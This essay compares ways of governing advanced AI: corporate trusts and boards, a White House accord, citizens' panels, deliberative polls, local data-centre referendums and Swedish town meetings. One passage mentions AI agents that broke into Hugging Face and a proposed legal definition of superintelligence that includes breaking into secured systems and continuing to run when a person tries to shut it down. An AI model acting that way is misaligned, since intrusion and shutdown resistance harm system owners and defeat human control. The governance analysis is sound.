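No public account describes the trustees removing a director or overruling the company. Sarah Kreps, who helped run the email experiment on state legislators, says the real test will come if "the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. Investors don't seem very worried. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the company went public in November 2026 at an expected value of more than $1.4 trillion. Few of them asked about its governance. They may assume the trust will seldom cost them money, or want the shares regardless.

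### Compared with a legislature

| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust | An elected legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Existing directors | The foundation's board | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Voters |
| Main source of information | The company's executives | The company's staff | The company's notices and reports | Briefings and hearings, with the power to compel evidence |
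| Strongest power | Dismissing the chief executive | Stopping a release | Replacing three of seven directors | Passing a law that binds every company |
| How members lose their place | Other directors vote them out | The foundation's board replaces them | Other trustees don't re-elect them | Voters choose someone else |

Appointment makes it much easier to put experts in charge. Voters rarely choose a candidate for knowing how to evaluate an AI model, whereas OpenAI could put Kolter on its foundation's board. Appointed members also don't need campaign money, so a super PAC can't use it to influence them. They can see confidential test results that a company would refuse to show most legislators.

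However, an expert body inside a company hears mostly from that company and can bind only that company. OpenAI's employees could escape their board by moving to Microsoft, but a law would have applied to Microsoft too. A company's staff and investors also cannot force legislators out in five days, because they have to wait for an election and persuade the voters.

Voters can also remove a legislator who serves a special interest. If three of Anthropic's five trustees came to see everything as the company does, they could keep electing like-minded successors, and the public could not vote them out. This might happen even if the trustees took no money, simply through years of contact with the same executives, as with the atomic energy committee.

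### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. By late October, Anthropic's board had a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House.

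A committee of this kind is only as independent as its board. At Meta, another signatory, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the stockholders' votes, so he can replace directors who obstruct him. The outside auditor may be a stronger check, because an auditor can compare what the company tells its committee with what it does. But if a company chooses and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one.

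On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government body to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists its four members, who report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

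None of them is an AI researcher. Clayton has an engineering degree and spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* (2026) adds that Michael was an executive at Uber and that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future. They do know how government and business work, and Trump has promised they will consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

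All four already have demanding government jobs, and they serve in an administration that has opposed strict rules on AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), he expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when banks and their regulators worked out models of financial risk. Trump has not said what powers the group will have. Its first task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Clayton has said the group will also consider what Congress might do.

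## Citizens' panels and ballot measures as alternatives

Voters, colleagues or a president chose the members of every small body discussed so far. A government could instead draw the members by lot, or let the whole public vote on the question. The case for leaving AI policy to elected or appointed people depends partly on how well these alternatives work. Several organizations have held citizens' panels on AI, in which people drawn by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. No country appears to have held a referendum on advanced AI, but in November 2026 dozens of American communities voted on the data centres that run it.

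### Sixty Belgians and three weekends

Belgium's foreign ministry ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organizers wrote to 16,200 people picked at random from an address database, and 1,170 volunteered. From these they chose 60 to reflect the population's mix of regions, languages, ages and education, with extra places for people under 25. Each received €320, the organizers arranged childcare and hotel rooms for those who needed them, and only three people dropped out.

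These measures helped poorer and busier people take part, but about 93% of those who received a letter didn't sign up. Quotas can correct for age or region, but not for interest in the subject. Before the first session, members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5.

The panel met for six days between February and April. If each day had six hours of sessions, members spent almost 50 times as long on AI as a British lawmaker did in a ControlAI briefing, though they used much of that time for discussion and writing. On the first day they saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, and experts then answered their questions. The organizers left out explanations of how AI works because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". They also asked the panel for a broad vision instead of recommendations, since detailed advice might soon be out of date.

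Members filled in the same questionnaire at the beginning and end.

| Average answer, out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The questionnaire measured attitudes, so it can't show how much members learned. There was also no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without the panel. The fall in worry about jobs is particularly hard to interpret, because the panel's own text included a prediction that AI would change about 60% of jobs and eliminate 7%. Members may have decided that new jobs would make up for the lost ones, or they may have become more comfortable with the technology for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

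The panel approved nine messages almost unanimously, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that the EU should take the lead on global agreements. Some members acknowledged their limits. One thought it logical that the panel had little to say on economics, because its members were less informed about the subject.

### Who chose what the panel heard

Petit and Oleart (2026), two political scientists who watched the sessions, thought the panel gave EU policy an artificial appearance of public support. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they report that most of the panel's more than 40 experts came from universities, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The members' reading list included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. One Microsoft employee sat on the committee that oversaw the panel, and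 two others were among the speakers and advisers.

The organizers also changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they saw as too much criticism of AI in the early sessions. That may explain part of the rise in trust. Even without this change, members were discussing how AI should develop, which left little room to ask whether some of it should be developed at all.

Petit and Oleart are critical of such panels in general, and their evidence is their own observation and interpretation. They describe the panel's economic proposals as mostly about private investment and low taxes. But the panel also suggested a tax on robots and warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy, which Microsoft is unlikely to have requested. The organizers influenced the discussion but did not fully control its outcome.

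The panel's timing limited what officials could do with the results. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, two months before the panel's first session. According to Press Club Brussels, the panel was concerned about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects, which EU policy did not sufficiently address. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* reports that a ministry official promised to pass the work on to politicians and that a vice-president of the European Commission spoke at the closing event. Neither the promise nor the speech committed anyone to act.

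Ireland gave a citizens' assembly much more influence. In 2017 its 99 members recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and parliament then put the question to a referendum, which passed in 2018. A panel on AI would have more effect if legislators promised beforehand to vote on its proposals.

### Stanford's deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give it time to study and discuss a subject, and survey it again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta on chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and for a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the surveys.

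The polling company YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people from its online panels, and a third expressed interest. Of those invited to the event, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group finished both surveys. People willing to give up a weekend for an event on AI may differ from people willing to complete a second questionnaire, so the groups might not be fully comparable. Chang and colleagues found the groups similar in age and sex, and weighted the results to match each country's population. Neither step corrects for curiosity about AI, so they don't justify the claim that the results apply to whole populations.

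The larger sample reduces the role of chance. If 55% of the public supports a rule, a perfectly random panel of 60 would still have a majority against it about 18% of the time. A panel of 393, the number of American participants, would have one about 2% of the time.

Participants met in two online sessions, according to Democracy Technologies, which observed the event. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Software moderated the small groups and prompted quiet members to speak. Participants then rated 38 proposals, including some on whether chatbots should tell users they are not human and whether people should be free to use them for romantic relationships.

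The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in every country, including from 50% to 54% in the United States. But agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, a well-documented problem, also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Participants seem to have learned about at least one of AI's faults while becoming more favourable to it overall. Some of the change may have come from using the products, since the share who had tried a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points.

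Meta selected the four countries and makes the kind of product that participants discussed. Meta wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the forum would complement advice from experts and others as the company developed its policies. Meta could therefore use the findings it liked and ignore the rest, although publishing the results lets outsiders check what it did.

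Later forums have discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In November 2025, Stanford held one with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, in which 503 people in the United States and India took part. Outside academics and non-profits checked the briefings, according to *People Shaping AI* by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if, for example, a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions, one of which was where users see the most value in agents. The answer is useful to companies designing a product, but a legislator would also need to know where the public sees the most danger.

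The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, also organized a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in 2025. The assembly met in person for four full days and wrote proposals for political authorities. Like the Belgian panel, it gave members much more time than the Stanford forums did.

### Whether a lottery prevents capture

Choosing members by lottery removes several opportunities for capture described in earlier sections. Members don't run election campaigns that a super PAC could fund, and a briber can't identify them until the draw. They also serve too briefly to build up obligations to lobbyists.

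But panel members have little protection against the people who run the panel. A US senator can hire staff, call a different witness and complain about the agenda to reporters, while most panel members arrive with no experience of the subject and leave after a few days. A sponsor that controls the question and the speakers can influence all the members at once, without speaking to any of them in private. This can lead them to make the same mistake, as can happen when legislators rely on a single briefing.

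Some safeguards would be easy to adopt. Supporters and opponents of a proposal could each choose a third of the speakers, with the panel choosing the rest. A parliament could also commission two panels on the same question from different organizers. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the parliament would know that chance or the organizers' methods had affected the outcome. Agreement would be more reassuring, though both panels could still share a mistake made by most experts.

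### What voters decided about data centres

On 3 November 2026, communities in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally for the whole year by the election website Ballotpedia, in which voters favoured greater limits in 46 of the 47 decided measures.

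None of the ten states in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) held a statewide vote, and many of the measures were milder than a ban, although the headline claims that all ten states voted to ban data centres. The most common measures capped electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. Others paused construction for 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

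| Place | What the measure would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Granville, Ohio | Ban all data centres | Over 82% in favour |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | Over 78% in favour |
| Upper Sandusky, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | Over 76% in favour |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require public hearings before approval of large industrial projects | Rejected |

The three Ohio results come from Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, and the Harwood result comes from Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Harwood was the only community to side with the industry.

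These places are not a random sample. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, which usually takes an organized opposition. In Upper Sandusky, a few people decided what the whole town would vote on. Opponents submitted 301 signatures, of which officials accepted 192. They then learned that they needed 212, and collected more signatures hours before the deadline. A group called Conserve Ohio had supplied lawyers to draft the text.

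Mother Jones also reports an estimate from Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the industry, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The ratio doesn't show how much either side spent, but if it is even roughly right, a very large spending advantage made little difference.

Voters had sources of information that advertisers couldn't control. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, found that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Residents could read their own bills, hear a nearby facility and see farmland disappear. Ohio has 257 data centres, so people there could also ask residents of neighbouring towns about their experience.

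The electorates were small too. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, reports 265,967 votes, or roughly 6,500 per measure. In an evenly divided town of that size, each voter would have about a 1% chance of deciding the result. The actual chance was close to zero because 77% of voters supported restrictions, so voters still had little reason to study the issue, a problem known as rational ignorance. But they did not need to study much because they had already learned a good deal from daily life.

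Local voters' experience can mislead them. A higher electricity bill doesn't show how much of the increase a data centre caused, which depends on how the utility sets its prices. Local voters also have little reason to count benefits that go to people elsewhere. The measures could help some owners of existing data centres because, according to a National Law Review forecast, new limits will reduce competition and let them charge higher rents.

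### Why superintelligence is a harder question

A town that bans large data centres can enforce its decision because it controls the land. If the ban turns out badly, the town loses some tax revenue and jobs, but voters can usually repeal it. No town could control superintelligence this way, and even a national ban would leave other countries free to build it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear, voters who allowed it might have no chance to reverse their decision. If it is safe and useful, a ban could lead to deaths by delaying new medicines, and those deaths would be hard to count.

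The question would also be much harder to word. An engineer can measure 25 megawatts, but the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, get into secured computer systems without permission and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Depending on how the criteria combine, the definition might cover systems that already exist, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most voters could not tell from the text which products it would prohibit, and many legislators would struggle too.

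Legislators can amend a bill after hearing that its definition is too broad, but voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the text as written. A measure that only voters can reverse, like the one in Kansas, would be particularly risky for AI policy because the technology changes within months.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

If a company's decision could kill people who had no part in it, those people have a strong claim to a say. This case for a public vote holds even if experts understand AI better than voters do. A surgeon knows more than a patient about the chance that an operation will fail, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Similarly, an AI researcher may be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but has no special knowledge of how large a chance everyone else should accept in exchange for faster medical research.

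Trey Dockendorf, who helped organize the Sunbury campaign, said the ban "gives us more of a say" in what happens to the community. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, presents a more limited principle, that people affected by a policy should be able to comment on it and understand the reasons for it. A legislature could satisfy that principle with hearings, but Dockendorf's neighbours wanted the power to refuse.

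The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient accepts a risk mainly for herself. In a referendum on superintelligence, a 51% majority would accept the risk for the other 49%, and for children and people in other countries. A vote in parliament has the same problem, and far fewer people consent. If this objection rules out a referendum, it is also a reason to hesitate before letting a legislature approve the risk, and a stronger reason to doubt a company's board.

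Consent also requires a fair description of the risk. Researchers disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, so the ballot paper could not simply give a number. The wording could also change the result, as it changed politicians' choices in the experiments on saving lives. The public might therefore decide a broad principle, such as whether developers must prove that a system is safe before they build it, and leave the legislature to define the tests. This works only if the legislature respects the principle, because a weak enough test could allow almost anything.

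### Town meetings and elected councils in Sweden

Researchers can't yet compare AI laws made by voters with those made by representatives, but Sweden once ran something close to an experiment on the two systems. From 1919, rural communities with more than 1,500 people had to elect a council, while smaller ones could keep their town meetings, where any eligible voter could attend and decide local business. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) used this rule to study how each system treated the poor between 1919 and 1938.

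A community of 1,490 people should be much like one of 1,510, except that the law requires the larger one to have a council. If spending changes suddenly at the threshold, the difference in government probably caused it. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom checked 22 characteristics from before the reform, such as income and voting in earlier elections, and found no similar jump. Communities could not easily misreport their population, because the state church kept the records.

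Many communities just below the threshold had councils anyway, so town meetings were only about 16 percentage points more common there than just above it. Welfare spending per person was about 10% lower. To estimate the effect of the town meeting itself, the researchers divided the difference in spending (in logarithms) by the difference in how common the meetings were:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.16}\approx 0.63,\qquad 1-e^{-0.63}\approx 47\%$$

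With these rounded figures, a town meeting spent about 47% less on welfare than a council would have. The main estimates, which adjust for the communities' earlier characteristics, range from 39% to 53% less. Those estimates imply that councils spent 64–113% more than town meetings, but the paper's summary gives the difference as 40–60% more. The effect is large either way, though it comes from a fairly small number of communities close to the threshold.

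### Why the meetings spent less

Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think the local elite had more influence over the meetings. The chairman was often a member of the elite, and he decided which proposals to put to a vote. Voting was usually by voice, so a farm worker who wanted higher welfare spending might have to say so in front of his employer. Anyone could ask for a secret ballot, but they had to speak up at the meeting to do so.

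Attendance averaged about 14% at the meetings for which figures survive, while turnout was above 50% in most council elections. Political parties could organize poor voters for an election every four years more easily than those voters could organize themselves for three or more meetings a year.

Two other findings support this explanation. The additional spending went to unemployed people and their families, who were often organized, while widows, the elderly and disabled people gained nothing. About a fifth of council elections had only one party, and the councils chosen in them spent much less on welfare than councils with competing parties. This suggests that having representatives was not enough to prevent capture, and that poor voters also needed parties to compete for their support.

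Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom suggest that Swiss referendums and Californian ballot initiatives may also be open to elite capture, but their evidence is about meetings. A modern referendum has a secret ballot and no chairman, and people can vote on it during a general election. The chairman's control of the agenda is the feature of meetings most likely to have an equivalent in ballot measures. In California, anyone who can pay people to collect signatures can put a question on the ballot, and an AI company could easily afford to do so.

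### Lower spending and opposite conclusions

Studies of referendums in Switzerland and the United States have also found that direct democracy tends to reduce spending, but some researchers think this reflects what most voters want. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann found that direct democracy modestly reduced spending by Swiss cantons. The economist John Matsusaka found that US states where citizens can propose laws have generally taxed and spent less since the 1970s. Opinion polls suggested that majorities wanted these policies, so he concluded that initiatives served the many and not a wealthy few. In his view, representatives spend more than voters want and referendums restrain them. In Sweden, by contrast, the meetings may have spent less than most residents wanted because most residents didn't attend.

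Spending alone can't show which system made better decisions. An extra krona looks the same in a town's accounts whether it went to a hungry family or a badly run poorhouse. Researchers would also need to know what the money achieved, such as whether fewer children died, and what residents wanted after hearing the arguments. Similarly, the strictness of an AI law doesn't show whether it is a good one. A referendum might produce a stricter law than a legislature because voters saw a danger that lobbyists had hidden, or because they misunderstood the technology.

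Benjamin Olken came closer to a direct comparison in an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. He randomly assigned some villages to choose a development project by a vote of all residents and others to choose it at a meeting of representatives. Both methods led to much the same kinds of project, but when residents voted themselves, they were far more satisfied and said they were more willing to contribute to the project. A referendum on AI might similarly make people more willing to accept a law without making the law more effective.
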